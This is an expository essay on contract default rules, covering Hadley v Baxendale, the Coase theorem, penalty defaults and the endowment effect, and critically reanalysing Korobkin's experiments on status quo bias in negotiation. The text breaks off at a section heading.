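# Default contract terms and how they shape what parties want

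## Default terms and the assumption that they leave preferences unchanged

A default term, or default rule, governs a contract on a point the parties have not settled. Suppose a shop pays a carrier to deliver a parcel by the next morning. Their contract fixes the price and the address, but it doesn't say who pays if the parcel comes late and the delay causes a loss the carrier could not have foreseen, such as a factory standing idle for a week because it needed a part in the parcel to reopen. The shop and the carrier may never have thought about this. If they end up in court, the court still has to decide who pays, and in England and most of the United States it will start from the rule in the 1854 case Hadley v Baxendale.

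The mill stood in Gloucester and belonged to Joseph and Jonah Hadley. In 1853, as Conway-Jones recounts in *How a Gloucester Flour Mill Made Legal History* (2016), the crank shaft of a steam engine there broke, and it had to go back to the engine's makers in Greenwich, who needed it as the pattern for a new one. The Hadleys paid the carriers Pickford & Co., whose senior partner was Joseph Baxendale, £2 4s. to take it. Through some neglect the shaft arrived late, the mill stood still for several days longer than it should have, and the Hadleys sued for the profits they had lost. A jury found for them. In the Court of Exchequer's *Hadley v. Baxendale*, the judges ordered a new trial, and Baron Alderson set out the rule that the next jury should follow. A party that breaks a contract owes damages for losses that arise naturally, in the usual course of things, from the breach. It also owes damages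 for losses that both parties could reasonably have had in mind, when they made the contract, as the probable result of breaking it. It owes nothing for the rest. Most millers who send off a broken shaft do not have to stop work, Alderson reasoned, and Pickford did not know that this one had. (The printed report is inconsistent here. In its statement of facts, the Hadleys' servant does tell Pickford's clerk that the mill has stopped.)

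In the parcel example, the rule makes the shop bear the loss from the factory's idle week. The rule is a default because the parties can agree to something else. Alderson observed that parties who know of special circumstances can agree on special terms for them, and a clause making the carrier liable for every loss, foreseeable or not, would have displaced the rule. Korobkin (1998), in *The Status Quo Bias and Contract Default Rules*, gives the ban on fraud in contract negotiations as an example of a mandatory rule, which binds the parties whatever they write. Lawmakers who want to protect one party from the other, or outsiders from both, gain little from a rule that the parties can write out of the contract.

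The vocabulary for distinguishing default rules from mandatory ones is fairly recent. Ayres (2012), in *Regulating Opt-Out*, recalls that contract scholars in the early 1980s had no settled terms and wrote of "background rules" or "backstop rules". Ayres also named the conditions that parties must meet to replace a default, such as using a particular word, "altering rules". Where to draw the line between default and mandatory rules is still a policy question. Schwartz and Sepe (2026), in *Deregulating Contracts*, argue that the law should repeal its restrictions on the procedural terms of commercial contracts or turn them into defaults.

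Lawyers call supplying a missing term gap-filling. It differs from interpretation, in which a court works out the meaning of the words the parties wrote. The usual guide for filling a gap is the hypothetical bargain, which is the term the parties would have agreed on if they had foreseen the matter and could negotiate without cost. Judge Richard Posner put this idea into American case law in 1991 in *Market Street Associates v. Frey*, where he wrote that the purpose of contract law is to give parties what they would have stipulated with complete knowledge of the future and costless negotiation. This approach assumes that the parties would have wanted a particular term, and that what they would have wanted does not depend on which term the law would otherwise have supplied.

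### The same bargain under either rule

*The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase 1960) provides the reasoning behind that presupposition. Suppose bearing the risk of an unforeseeable loss costs the shop $10 per parcel, which is what an insurer would charge, but costs the carrier only $6, because the carrier can take more care with urgent boxes. Under the *Hadley* rule, the shop bears the risk unless the contract shifts it. The shop would pay up to $10 to do so and the carrier would accept anything above $6, so at a price of $8 each gains $2. If the default instead made the carrier liable for everything, the carrier would pay at most $6 to shift the risk and the shop would want at least $10 to accept it. They would make no deal, so the carrier ends up with the risk under both rules.

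One party pays the other to change the term under only one of the two defaults. That difference may vanish because the parties are still negotiating the delivery charge, and a carrier that is liable by default can ask for a higher one. Some economists have therefore predicted that the choice of default affects neither the term the parties choose nor how they share the gains.

Coase's example was a cattle-raiser whose herd strays onto a neighbour's crops. A third steer destroys $3 worth of crop each year. If the law makes the cattle-raiser liable, keeping the third steer costs him $3 in damages. If it does not, the farmer would pay him up to $3 to give that steer up, so keeping it costs him the $3 he could have had. The herd is the same size either way. Coase concluded that the final result is "independent of the legal position" as long as bargaining is free, and later writers named this the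 Coase theorem. His argument assumes that it makes no difference to a person whether he loses $3 or fails to gain it.

Coase called the assumption that bargaining costs nothing very unrealistic. People have to find each other, negotiate, draft the contract and check that the other side keeps to it. Economists call the expenses of doing this transaction costs. In the parcel example, the shop and the carrier together gain $4 by moving the risk to the carrier. If a lawyer's time for the extra clause costs them $5, they will leave the *Hadley* rule in place and the risk will stay with the party that handles it worse. Transaction costs are why the content of a default came to seem important.

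### Majoritarian and penalty defaults

If transaction costs are the problem, lawmakers can reduce them by choosing the default term that most parties would have written themselves. Scholars call this a majoritarian default. Fewer parties then have to pay to draft their own term, and when bargaining is too expensive, fewer are left with a term that does not suit them. Commentators have defended much of the Uniform Commercial Code, the model statute behind American sales law, on this ground. The Code supplies a time of delivery, a place of delivery and even a price when parties leave them out.

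Choosing the default that most parties prefer only approximates choosing the one that costs the least to contract around. Suppose 60 out of 100 pairs of parties prefer limited liability and can write it into a contract for $1, while the other 40 prefer full liability and would need $3 to write that in. A limited-liability default makes the 40 pairs spend $120 in total, while a full-liability default makes the 60 pairs spend $60, so full liability is the cheaper default even though most pairs prefer limited liability.

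Finding out what most parties want is also hard. Reading contracts to see which terms people choose can mislead when the law already supplies a default, because the people who write an express term are mostly those whom the default does not suit. Schwartz and Scott (2020) argue more generally that the drafters of American default rules lacked the local knowledge of particular trades that efficient rules would have required, and so fell back on broad standards for courts to apply across all trades.

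In 1989 Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner described another way for parties to end up with a bad term, even when drafting costs almost nothing. One party may deliberately withhold information. A miller, for example, might stand to lose far more than most from the late delivery of a shaft. Under a full-liability rule he is covered without disclosing this, and he has a reason not to disclose it, since a carrier with market power would charge him more if it knew. The carrier then gives his shaft ordinary care when special care would be worthwhile. In Ayres and Gertner's account, disclosure would increase the total gain from the contract but reduce the miller's share.

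Ayres and Gertner proposed setting the default against the better-informed party. Under the *Hadley* rule, the miller gets no cover for his unusual losses unless he asks for it, and by asking he tells the carrier what it needs to know. They called this a penalty default because at least one party dislikes it and lawmakers choose it for that reason. If the problem is instead that carriers know the law and their customers do not, the same reasoning favours full liability, which would force the carrier to raise the subject whenever it wanted to limit its liability.

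Asking for a different term can also make the other party wary. A carrier that asks to limit its liability may seem to expect delays, and a customer who haggles over legal clauses may seem likely to sue. These points, which Jason Johnston and Lisa Bernstein developed in the early 1990s, help explain why parties sometimes accept a term that suits neither of them.

The two schools agreed that a default would not matter if bargaining costs little and neither side withholds information, because the parties would reach the right term whatever the law supplied. Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel asked whether the choice between limited and full liability matters for corporations that are free to contract around it, and answered "yes, but probably not much". Parties may also choose not to invoke a default, even a badly chosen one, after something has gone wrong. For example, a carrier that values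 the shop's business might pay for the losses from the idle factory even though the *Hadley* rule lets it refuse.

### The assumption that both schools share

Korobkin noticed that all of this work rests on a seldom-stated premise, which he called preference exogeneity: the choice of default does not change what the parties prefer. In his example, some buyers prefer to receive goods on Tuesdays and others on Wednesdays. On the standard view, a law that makes Tuesday the default will not change any buyer's preference. Some Wednesday buyers may end up with Tuesday deliveries because changing the day is too much trouble, but they will still prefer Wednesday.

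With liability, the assumption is more about how strongly shippers prefer a term than which term they prefer. Every shipper would rather have full cover than limited cover at the same price. On the standard view, how much more a shipper would pay for full cover should depend on the size of the possible loss, the cost of insurance and the care the carrier usually takes, but not on which term is the default.

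According to Korobkin, the theorists who relied on this premise offered no evidence for it. They took it from rational-choice theory, in which people compare the end states their choices might produce. Full liability at a given price is the same end state whether it comes from a default or a special clause, so it should have the same value. Korobkin argued that this is false because parties see the default as part of the status quo and want it more for that reason. He supported this claim with experiments on law students. He also distinguished it from an older suggestion that a legal rule persuades people over time that it is the right rule, since people can prefer the status quo without respecting the law.

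Testing such a claim requires a measure of how much somebody wants a term, and economists use two. Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most a person would give to obtain something. Willingness to accept (WTA) is the least the person would take to part with it. If paying a sum is equivalent to forgoing it, as Coase held, WTP and WTA should be nearly equal for small stakes. An endowment effect is a gap between them that arises because owning an entitlement makes people value it more. Status quo bias is a preference for an option because it is the present state of affairs or what will result from doing nothing. Many writers use "endowment effect" and "status quo bias" interchangeably. Korobkin preferred "status quo bias" for contract terms, and his reason is also the main objection to his thesis.

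### Mugs, portfolios and car insurance

The standard demonstration of the endowment effect is a coffee mug experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), reported in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*. They ran a series of markets with 44 economics students at Cornell University, starting with tokens that each student could redeem for a different stated sum. Theory predicted 11 trades in each token market, and the students made 12, 11 and 10, so they understood the procedure and nothing about it discouraged trade. The experimenters then gave every second student a mug, priced at $6 in the university bookstore, and opened a market in mugs under the same rules.

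The 22 mugs were handed out at random, so about half of them should have been traded. There were 4, 1, 2 and 2 trades in the four rounds, any of which could have been the one that counted. The median owner would not sell for less than $5.25, while the median buyer would pay $2.75 in the first round and $2.25 after that, so practice did not close the gap.

In a companion experiment at Simon Fraser University, which Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler describe in *Anomalies* (1991), some students received a mug and named a selling price, with a median of $7.12. Others had no mug and named a buying price, with a median of $2.87. A third group, also without mugs, chose at each price between a mug and the cash. Their median was $3.12, although they faced the same decision as the sellers, to leave with a mug or with the money. Most of the gap between selling and buying prices therefore seems to come from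 reluctance to give the mug up. The same article reports a study in which students who had received a pen were much more likely than others to choose a pen over chocolate (56 percent against 24 percent). They did not rate pens as more attractive, however, so a high asking price need not mean that the owner has come to like the thing more.

Suppose the shop and the carrier behave similarly. Under the *Hadley* rule, the carrier starts with limited liability. If having it makes the carrier ask $12 to give it up, twice the $6 that the risk really costs, the shop's $10 offer is too low and the shop keeps the risk. If the default is reversed, the shop starts with full cover and wants $20 to give it up. The carrier still offers only $6, so it keeps the risk. The default decides the outcome even though bargaining is free and neither side is hiding anything. The doubling comes from the mug experiments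 and may not hold for contract clauses, but in this example the default would decide the outcome at any carrier asking price above $10.

William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser showed in 1988 that people can be more likely to choose an option when it is the status quo, even in a hypothetical choice. They gave questionnaires to 486 students of business and public policy. One question asked students to imagine inheriting a large sum from a great-uncle and choosing among a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, treasury bills and municipal bonds. In other versions, most of the inheritance was already invested in one of the four, and students were told that the taxes and commissions on any change would be insignificant. Students chose each investment most often when the money was already in it and least often when the money was in another.

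This result has held up in part. Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the original questions with two online samples of just over 300 Americans each. They calculated that the original study had, on average, only slightly more than a 50% chance of detecting effects of the size it reported. The bias appeared clearly in a question about dividing a road-safety budget, and also in one about choosing between college jobs. In the question about an inherited portfolio, the differences for all four investments were in the predicted direction, but those for the moderate-risk and high-risk companies were not statistically significant. A question about the colour of a new car gave little or no support for the bias.

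Xiao and colleagues suggest that the failure occurred because changing the colour takes one word to the dealer and the buyer knows exactly what will result, whereas in the other questions a reader could still imagine some trouble or uncertainty in switching. If they are right, part of the apparent preference for the status quo is a sensible response to trouble or uncertainty that the experimenter failed to rule out. Liability clauses have uncertain consequences almost by definition, so one might expect parties to prefer the default there, but it would be unclear how much of that preference was a bias.

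Around 1990, New Jersey and Pennsylvania began to let drivers choose between a cheaper car insurance policy with a restricted right to sue and a more expensive one with the full right. The cheaper policy was the default in New Jersey, and the more expensive one was the default in Pennsylvania. Xiao and colleagues cite a 1993 study by Eric Johnson and others in which 75 percent of Pennsylvania drivers kept the full right to sue, while only 20 percent of New Jersey drivers paid to get it. No obvious difference in preferences between drivers in the two states would explain the gap.

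The insurance figures do not show why drivers kept the default, however. Many may have ignored the form. In an earlier survey, which Kahneman and colleagues report in *Anomalies*, two groups made a hypothetical choice between the two plans. The right to sue was kept by 53 percent when it was the default and bought by 23 percent when it was not. That 30-point gap arose among people who had the question in front of them and no paperwork to do. The gap between the states was 55 points. Inertia probably explains some of the difference between the two gaps, but surveys and purchases differ in too many ways for that difference to be a good measure of it.

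The pattern found with mugs can also appear with legal rights. In a 1980 study that Korobkin discusses, people in the south-western United States considered a factory whose smoke would cut visibility from 75 miles to 50. Those who read that the factory had a right to pollute would pay an average of $4.75 per family per month to stop it. Those who read that residents had a right to block the factory wanted $24.47 to let it open. Korobkin concedes that respondents may have skewed their answers to influence what somebody would later pay.

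### Whether a default is anything to hold

Korobkin gives a good reason not to go straight from mugs to contracts. A mug owner who refuses every offer still has the mug, but a carrier that refuses every offer has no contract, and a rule limiting its liability for late parcels is worth nothing if it has no parcels to carry. A default gives a party nothing until the other side has agreed both to deal and to leave the default alone. Korobkin called it, at most, an "illusory endowment". Whatever a party gains from the default is a share of a surplus that the two sides create by signing, and its division should depend on their bargaining strength and skill. On this reasoning, negotiators have nothing to become attached to, and they should settle on the most efficient term under any default, as the Coase theorem predicts.

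The car insurance case is only a partial answer. It concerns a contract term, but the law let drivers choose between the two policies. A driver could therefore keep the default without the insurer's consent, whereas the shop and the carrier each need the other's consent.

Richard Craswell had raised the same doubt about warranties in 1991. Suppose the law includes a warranty in every sale unless the seller disclaims it. A shopper who has not yet bought the product might think of the warranty as already hers and want a lot of money to give it up. Or she might see it as just another feature of something she does not own, and place no extra value on it.

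## The first experiments on contract terms, 1988 to 1998

The first experiment to bear on Craswell's question took place ten years before Korobkin's, among students of labour law and industrial relations. Schwab (1988), in *A Coasean Experiment on Contract Presumptions*, had them negotiate an agreement between a company and a trade union. He gave different students opposite accounts of what would happen if the agreement did not deal with moving work to another plant. ("Presumption" was his word for a default term.)

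### A union, a company and a relocation clause

McAdams (1998), reviewing experiments in law and economics, describes the procedure. The students had to settle four matters: the hourly wage, the number of vacation days, noise in the plant, and whether the company could move work to its non-union plant during the agreement. Each negotiator had a private sheet listing the points each outcome would earn. Negotiators could talk about their points but could not show the sheet, so they could bluff. Nobody earned money, but the points counted towards the students' grades.

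For half of the negotiating teams, a clause forbidding relocation was worth 300 points to the union, and keeping it out was worth 200 to management. For the other half, the values were reversed. Within each half, some teams learned that management could relocate work unless the agreement said otherwise, and the rest that it could not unless the agreement allowed it. If Coase was right, the contract should have banned relocation whenever the union valued the ban more, which was half the time under either default.

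The exercise produced 108 contracts, 54 under each default. Korobkin reports that teams agreed on a relocation clause in 31 contracts (57.4 percent) when the default allowed relocation and in 28 (51.9 percent) when the default forbade it. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about seven times in ten. Korobkin took the difference as a slight lean towards the default, which is right if the clause permitted relocation. But the clause that earned the union its points was a ban, and if he was counting bans, the lean was away from the default.

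Either way, the result is too imprecise to show that the default had no effect. With 54 contracts on each side, the figures are compatible with a shift of up to about 24 percentage points in one direction or 13 in the other. Many teams also bargained badly for reasons unrelated to the default. The side that valued the relocation term more got its way in only 70 of the 108 contracts, and only 20 percent of the contracts captured every available gain. Subjects did much better in Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer's 1982 experiments, which offered cash payments and a single choice. In one version, 23 of 24 pairs reached the outcome with the highest combined payment. McAdams suggests that Schwab's students may have had too many issues to handle at once, or too little reason to try hard.

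The default did affect which side did well. Union negotiators got better contracts overall when the default on relocation favoured them, and management did worse. McAdams reports that Schwab explained this by suggesting that students acted as if they had to buy the right from the side the default favoured. They therefore treated the default as something that side owned, but not necessarily because they had become attached to it. Once the two sides are likely to agree on wages and vacations, the default on relocation will apply unless they agree to change it, so a shrewd negotiator whom it favours will demand something in return for giving it up.

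Korobkin thought the question was still open for a different reason. Schwab's students knew exactly how many points each clause would bring them, while a real union that wins a ban on relocation cannot know whether the company would ever have moved. In another article, Schwab himself had described a relocation clause as essentially insurance, which is useful only if the future is uncertain. Korobkin believed that people hold on to the status quo mainly when a change might turn out badly, and he cited an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel and Efrat Neter. More than 90 percent of their subjects would swap a pen for an identical one for a small payment, but fewer than half would swap a lottery ticket for another with the same chance of winning.

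A simpler problem is that Schwab's points sheets fixed how much each negotiator should want the clause. A student with 300 points at stake had no reason to want it more just because the law already favoured the union. If defaults work by changing how much people want a term, assigning those preferences in advance leaves the default little to change. The experiment is therefore a reasonable test of whether bargainers with fixed aims reach the same contract under either default, but a poor test of preference exogeneity.

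### Advising NextDay

Korobkin let his subjects decide for themselves what a term was worth. They were 151 students at the University of Illinois College of Law, near the end of their first year, who had taken contract law the previous autumn. Nearly everyone present in class took part. The survey was unpaid and took about fifteen minutes.

Each student played a lawyer for NextDay, an overnight carrier that was about to start shipping orders for a catalogue company called Gifts, Inc. The catalogue company's last carrier had charged $20 a parcel, and NextDay's price was not yet settled. The students read that at the end of the year NextDay would review how it had fared under the contract and then decide whether to keep them as its lawyers.

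The students advised on up to three issues. For each issue, Korobkin told some students that their state's law supplied one term and told others that it supplied the opposite term. No student saw both versions of an issue, so all his comparisons are between groups.

Law students might ignore an invented rule that contradicts what they have just learned, so Korobkin told them to rely only on the law as the survey described it. After each issue, he asked whether the description matched their own understanding of the law. The answers of students who noticed a mismatch did not differ significantly from those of the other students.

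He also guarded against the skewed answers that may have affected the factory-smoke survey. He asked the students for their bottom line and told them they would try to negotiate something better. On one issue he also asked for their opening offer or demand. He excluded four students whose opening figure was inconsistent with their bottom line, such as an opening demand below the least they would accept.

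### Liability for late parcels

One issue was the choice between limited and full liability for a late parcel. Every student who advised on it read the same estimate by NextDay's accountants. The accountants were more than 95 percent sure that full liability would cost NextDay an average of $0 to $10 more per parcel than limited liability, but they could not narrow the range further.

When the default was limited liability, Gifts, Inc. proposed a clause for full liability, and 26 students named the smallest extra charge per parcel that NextDay should accept in return. Their average willingness to accept (WTA) was $6.96. When the default was full liability, NextDay wanted a clause limiting its liability, and 28 students named the largest discount it should offer in return. Their average willingness to pay (WTP) was $4.46. Both groups priced the difference between the same two contracts, so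 their averages should have been about equal if the default did not affect preferences.

The $2.50 gap is sizeable relative to a shipping price of about $20, and one that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries. Because the groups were small, the data are consistent with a true gap of anywhere from about $1.20 to $3.80. Three of the 26 students would not accept full liability at any price. Korobkin counted them as if they had asked for $10, the highest price on the form, which if anything understates the gap. Without them, the average WTA is $6.57, still far above $4.46.

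No group in the experiment started without a default, as the Simon Fraser students who chose between a mug and cash did, so nobody measured what the term was worth to a lawyer who neither had it nor lacked it. The buyers' average is closer than the sellers' to $5, the middle of the accountants' range, but this doesn't show that the default mostly made sellers ask for more, because a cautious lawyer might well have valued the term above $5.

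### How often would the lawyers make a deal?

A few extreme answers could have produced the gap between the averages, so Korobkin also calculated how often lawyers with these prices would agree to replace the default. He imagined each of the 26 students who had named a minimum charge negotiating against lawyers for Gifts, Inc. He assumed that those lawyers would pay no more for full liability than the other 28 students would pay for limited liability. This gives 26 × 28 = 728 pairs, and a pair makes a deal if the buyer's maximum is at least the seller's minimum.

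Readers can rebuild the count from the answers Korobkin lists. For example, eight students would pay up to $5, and 11 would accept $5 or less, so they form 88 pairs that would make a deal.

| Most the buyer would pay per parcel | Buyers naming this amount | Sellers who would accept it | Pairs that make a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9 | 1 | 18 | 18 |
| $8 | 1 | 17 | 17 |
| $7 | 3 | 14 | 42 |
| $6 | 2 | 12 | 24 |
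| $5 | 8 | 11 | 88 |
| $4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| $3 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| $2 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| $0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 28 | | 216 |

Korobkin then added the mirror case, in which full liability is the default, Gifts, Inc. is the seller and NextDay is the buyer. He used the same two lists of prices, so this added another 728 pairs and 216 deals but no new evidence. The total is 432 deals in 1,456 negotiations, or just under 30 percent. If the default made no difference, he expected deals in about half of them, because the party without its preferred term would value the term more than the other party about half the time.

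In 84 of the 216 deals, the two prices are equal, usually because both were $5. If ties count as deals, two groups with identical preferences would make a deal more than half the time, so a benchmark of 50 percent is slightly too low. Counting each tie as half a deal corrects this and gives a rate of 174 out of 728, or 24 percent. Korobkin's own figure therefore slightly understates the drop.

The assumptions behind the count are a bigger worry than the ties. None of the students played a lawyer for Gifts, Inc., and nobody bargained. The expected rate of 50 percent also depends on the two companies being, on average, equally good at bearing the risk. If the carrier could bear it for $4 a parcel less than the shipper, a gap of $2.50 would often be too small to stop them from shifting the risk to the carrier.

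### The impossibility excuse and its two sets of figures

The second issue was who pays when an unforeseen event beyond NextDay's control makes on-time delivery impossible or commercially unreasonable. NextDay owes damages as it would for any other breach, unless the contract includes an impossibility excuse, in which case it only refunds the shipping charge. This time the students had no estimate of the cost. They knew only that the contract would bring in about $2 million a year, of which 20 percent, or $400,000, would be profit.

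When the law supplied the excuse, 22 students advised NextDay to demand at least $302,000, on average, to give it up. When the law did not, 25 students advised NextDay to pay at most $78,000, on average, to get the excuse. When Korobkin paired the answers as before, only 22 percent of the negotiations ended in a deal.

The ratio between the two averages is almost four to one, compared with about one and a half to one for late parcels. That fits Korobkin's view that uncertainty strengthens the preference for the default. But the question format also differed. Students pricing liability for late parcels had to choose from a list that stopped at $10, while here they could write in any sum. Nine of the 22 sellers asked for more than $200,000. For the group's average to reach $302,000, those nine must have asked for more than $500,000 on average, which is more than NextDay would earn from the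 contract in a year.

Korobkin (1998), in *Inertia and Preference in Contract Negotiation*, gives quite different averages, $188,000 and $56,000, for the same answers from the same two groups of students. He explains in a footnote that a few very high answers skewed the data and that the new figures are geometric means.

A geometric mean multiplies n answers together and takes the nth root. If three lawyers ask for $50,000, $100,000 and $800,000, the ordinary mean is about $317,000, but the geometric mean is about $159,000 because the one huge demand counts for less. The geometric mean is a sensible choice for answers like these, and it changes the conclusion little. The sellers' figure is 3.9 times the buyers' by the ordinary mean and 3.4 times by the geometric mean. The median seller asked for $200,000, while the median buyer would pay between $50,000 and $75,000.

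### Who pays the lawyers

On both issues, one term was obviously better for NextDay, so the default could change only how much better the students thought it was. To test whether a default could also change which term they preferred, Korobkin asked who should pay the legal fees if the two companies went to court. Each side could pay its own, as is usual in the United States, or the loser could pay for both. The students read arguments for and against, and it was not clear which rule would favour NextDay.

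Most students who had a default preferred it, whichever it was. When the default was that each side pays its own legal fees, 59 percent preferred that rule (10 of 17 students). When the default was that the loser pays, only 28 percent preferred paying their own (5 of 18). A third group read that the law supplied neither provision and that the contract had to contain one of them, and 65 percent chose to pay their own (11 of 17).

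Korobkin reports this result as statistically significant, but his test is too generous. He treated the 65 percent from the third group as the true share of students who would prefer to pay their own fees if there were no default, and then tested whether the other groups departed from it. That share is a rough estimate because it is based on only 17 people. The more natural test compares the two groups that had opposite defaults, 10 out of 17 against 5 out of 18. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a probability of about 9 percent that chance would produce a difference at least as extreme, which is suggestive but not significant by the usual standard of 5 percent.

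Korobkin himself points out another reason to doubt the third group as a baseline. Every American law student knows the American rule, under which each side normally pays its own lawyers. Students who read that their state had no rule may still have thought of the American rule as normal, and their answers were close to those of the group that had it as the default. If they did, the study had two groups with roughly the same default and none without one. That would make the change in the loser-pays group more striking in one way, because a sentence about an imaginary state's law seems to have outweighed a rule the students knew well.

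### Explanations that leave preferences unchanged

A gap between two groups does not refute preference exogeneity if the groups differed in something besides the default, or if people with unchanged preferences would have answered this way. Korobkin considered several such explanations and rejected them all, though with better grounds for some than for others.

He has good reason to rule out transaction costs as the explanation. In the first two issues, the companies were already negotiating, the new clause was already written, and the students only had to name a price. A high price took no more work than a low one. On legal fees, they only had to say which of two rules they favoured. A student might still have imagined some trouble that the survey did not mention, as Xiao and colleagues suspect their subjects did, but avoiding imagined paperwork seems unlikely to be worth $2.50 on every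 parcel.

His second article leaves open a subtler reason to prefer the default term. A term that the law supplies is likely to appear in many contracts, so courts will have interpreted it and lawyers will know how to use it, and a company could reasonably pay something for that familiarity. Korobkin thought this unlikely to explain his results, since there were only two terms to choose from on each issue and both were probably common. But he conceded that his first experiments could not rule it out, and he ran others to test it.

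Students may also have favoured a term because it sounded normal or well tried, and the first study could not separate that from the effect of its being the default. The survey's wording made this problem worse. On legal fees, it labelled the answer that kept the default "stay with the usual fee allocation rule". In the limited-liability version of the late-parcels issue, it called limited liability the "traditional" rule.

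Private information is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Gifts, Inc. proposed changing the term under one default and NextDay proposed it under the other, so the two groups differed in who was asking as well as in the default rule. As in Ayres and Gertner's argument for penalty defaults, asking for full cover can reveal that a shipper has a lot to lose, so a careful lawyer for NextDay might raise the price if Gifts, Inc. asked for it.

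Korobkin replied that any shipper would like full liability, so the students learned nothing from the request. He added that Gifts, Inc. never indicated how much it would pay, and that the accountants had already based their estimate on its past shipments. The estimate is the better answer because both groups had it. But the students had no such estimate when they priced the impossibility excuse, and the gap was larger for that term. Korobkin argued that if students did infer something from the request by Gifts, Inc., those in the other group should have inferred as much from NextDay's own wish for the excuse and offered more for it. This argument is less convincing because a lawyer learns little about the other company's hidden losses from what the lawyer's own client wants.

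The question about legal fees avoids this problem because neither company proposed anything, but it also has the weakest statistical result.

Spite seems unlikely to explain the prices. A student might have asked for a high price just to stop Gifts, Inc. from getting what it wanted, so Korobkin asked everyone at the end whether their feelings about the company were positive, negative or neutral. Prices did not differ significantly with the answers. Groups of about 25 are too small to rule out a small effect, but nothing in the story gave the students a reason to dislike the catalogue company.

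The buyers' answers probably can't be explained by a lack of money. This is a common objection to comparing WTP with WTA, since people's wealth limits what they can pay but not what they can demand. But NextDay was a large company resembling Federal Express, and it would have paid for late parcels with a discount on future shipments, not with cash. The choice about legal fees involved no payment at all.

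A limit of this sort could matter only for the impossibility excuse. NextDay expected to earn $400,000 a year from the contract. If its lawyer thought the risk would cost $600,000, it would be reasonable to demand $600,000 for taking it on, but not to pay that much to get rid of it, because NextDay would do better to walk away. The same preferences would then produce a high WTA and a lower WTP. Korobkin reran the comparison without the demands above $400,000, which he regarded as outliers, and the difference remained highly significant. That check also addresses this problem, which arises only above $400,000.

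Attitudes to risk cannot explain the gap in any simple way. Full liability is the riskier term for NextDay, so a lawyer who dislikes risk will ask for more to accept it and also pay more to avoid it, while one who enjoys risk will ask for less and pay less. Either attitude moves the two averages in the same direction, but the students who were selling asked for a lot and those who were buying offered little. Supposing that a favourable default made NextDay seem richer does not help either. People usually become more willing to take risks as they get richer, so the group with the unfavourable default should have been more cautious and offered more for limited liability, but it offered less.

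### From the classroom to a negotiation

Neither Schwab nor Korobkin paid subjects for their choices, and Korobkin's subjects did not bargain with anyone, as Sloof, Oosterbeek and Sonnemans (2006) point out in *On the Importance of Default Breach Remedies*. Korobkin defends hypothetical questions on the ground that he relied only on differences between groups. If students are careless or unrealistic when nothing is at stake, that should affect both groups equally and leave the gap between them unchanged. This defence works for general carelessness, but not if people without a real stake depend more on whatever starting point the question gives them, because the starting point in Korobkin's study was the default.

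The students were also not yet lawyers. Korobkin doubted that experience would make much difference, because practice improves judgment only with useful feedback. A lawyer may learn that a clause turned out badly for a client, but rarely learns whether accepting it was a bad risk at the time. This is plausible, but he couldn't check it because the study included no practising lawyers.

Korobkin asked the students to act as lawyers for NextDay, which was going to judge its lawyers by how the contract turned out. A lawyer who talks a client out of the usual legal rule and is then unlucky has to justify that advice, while one who kept the rule can blame the law. Korobkin accepted that a lawyer in this position might be more cautious than the client would be. The prices may therefore reflect the lawyers' concern for their jobs, even if the default did not change how much NextDay itself wanted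 limited liability.

For commercial contracts, that could still be enough to keep a default in place. Some economists would expect competition to drive out companies that turn down profitable terms, but Korobkin replied that companies act only through people, such as the lawyer who advises and the executive who approves. He also thought the losses would be too small for competition to correct, because a carrier that consistently accepted a slightly worse rule for unlikely events would lose some profit but probably stay in business.

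## Why parties keep default terms

The NextDay experiments showed that law students valued a term more when the law supplied it, but did not show why. In his second article of 1998, Korobkin proposed that negotiators favour whichever term will apply if they do nothing, whether or not the law supplies it. That term is usually the legal default, but it can also be a clause in a printed form or in the first draft one side proposes. He called this the inertia theory of contract negotiation. A competing economic explanation involves no bias.

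### Terms that gain from wide use

In the mid-1990s Marcel Kahan and Michael Klausner compared contract terms to products like the telephone, which becomes more useful as more people own one. Parties who use a common clause benefit because courts and lawyers are familiar with it. Kahan and Klausner called these learning benefits when the familiarity comes from past use of the clause, and network benefits when it comes from other people's present and future use. If most parties keep a default term, anyone else who keeps it gets both.

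Suppose a company would gain $3,000 from the content of a different term but values the familiarity of the default at $5,000. It does better to keep the default. A company that would gain $10,000 from the different term's content, and values familiarity the same, does better to switch. Across many companies, a term will be more popular when it is the default, even though no company has changed how much it values the content of either term.

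To test this explanation, Korobkin gave other groups of students versions of the impossibility question in which the familiar term was not the default. The impossibility excuse frees NextDay from paying damages when an unforeseen event stops a delivery. In one version, 23 students read that their state had refused the excuse until last year, when a new law made it the default. They named the smallest payment NextDay should accept to give it up. Another 24 students read that the state had stopped allowing the excuse last year, and they named the most NextDay should pay to get it.

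In both groups, the old rule had the advantage of past cases and lawyers' habits. Students who cared about that advantage should have asked less for an excuse that was new and offered more for one that was long established, which would have narrowed the gap. Instead, the first group asked for $139,000 and the second offered $31,000, a ratio of 4.5 to one, compared with 3.4 to one in the original version, where the default had no history. All the figures for the excuse in this section are geometric means.

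Korobkin conceded that network benefits could still have influenced the students, who might have expected other companies to move to the new default. The survey's wording makes this a little less likely than he allowed, because it described the old rule as the law in most states, so contracts in those states would keep producing cases about it.

He dealt with network benefits more directly by telling 36 students that most shipping contracts, including most of NextDay's, replace the default. Half had the excuse by default, learned that the industry usually gives it up, and asked for $63,000 to do so. The other half had no excuse by default, learned that the industry usually adds one, and offered $20,000 for it. The ratio was 3.2 to one, about the same as in the original version, even though network benefits now favoured replacing the default.

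The two averages are harder to explain than the gap between them, since both are only about a third of the original averages. A preference for common terms would explain why the sellers asked for less, because giving up the excuse would put NextDay in line with its competitors. But the same preference should have led the buyers to offer more, and they also offered less. Perhaps students in both groups decided that the excuse could not matter much if companies traded it away so readily. Each group had only 18 students, too few to settle this, but network benefits alone don't explain the buyers' answers.

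### A printed form against the law

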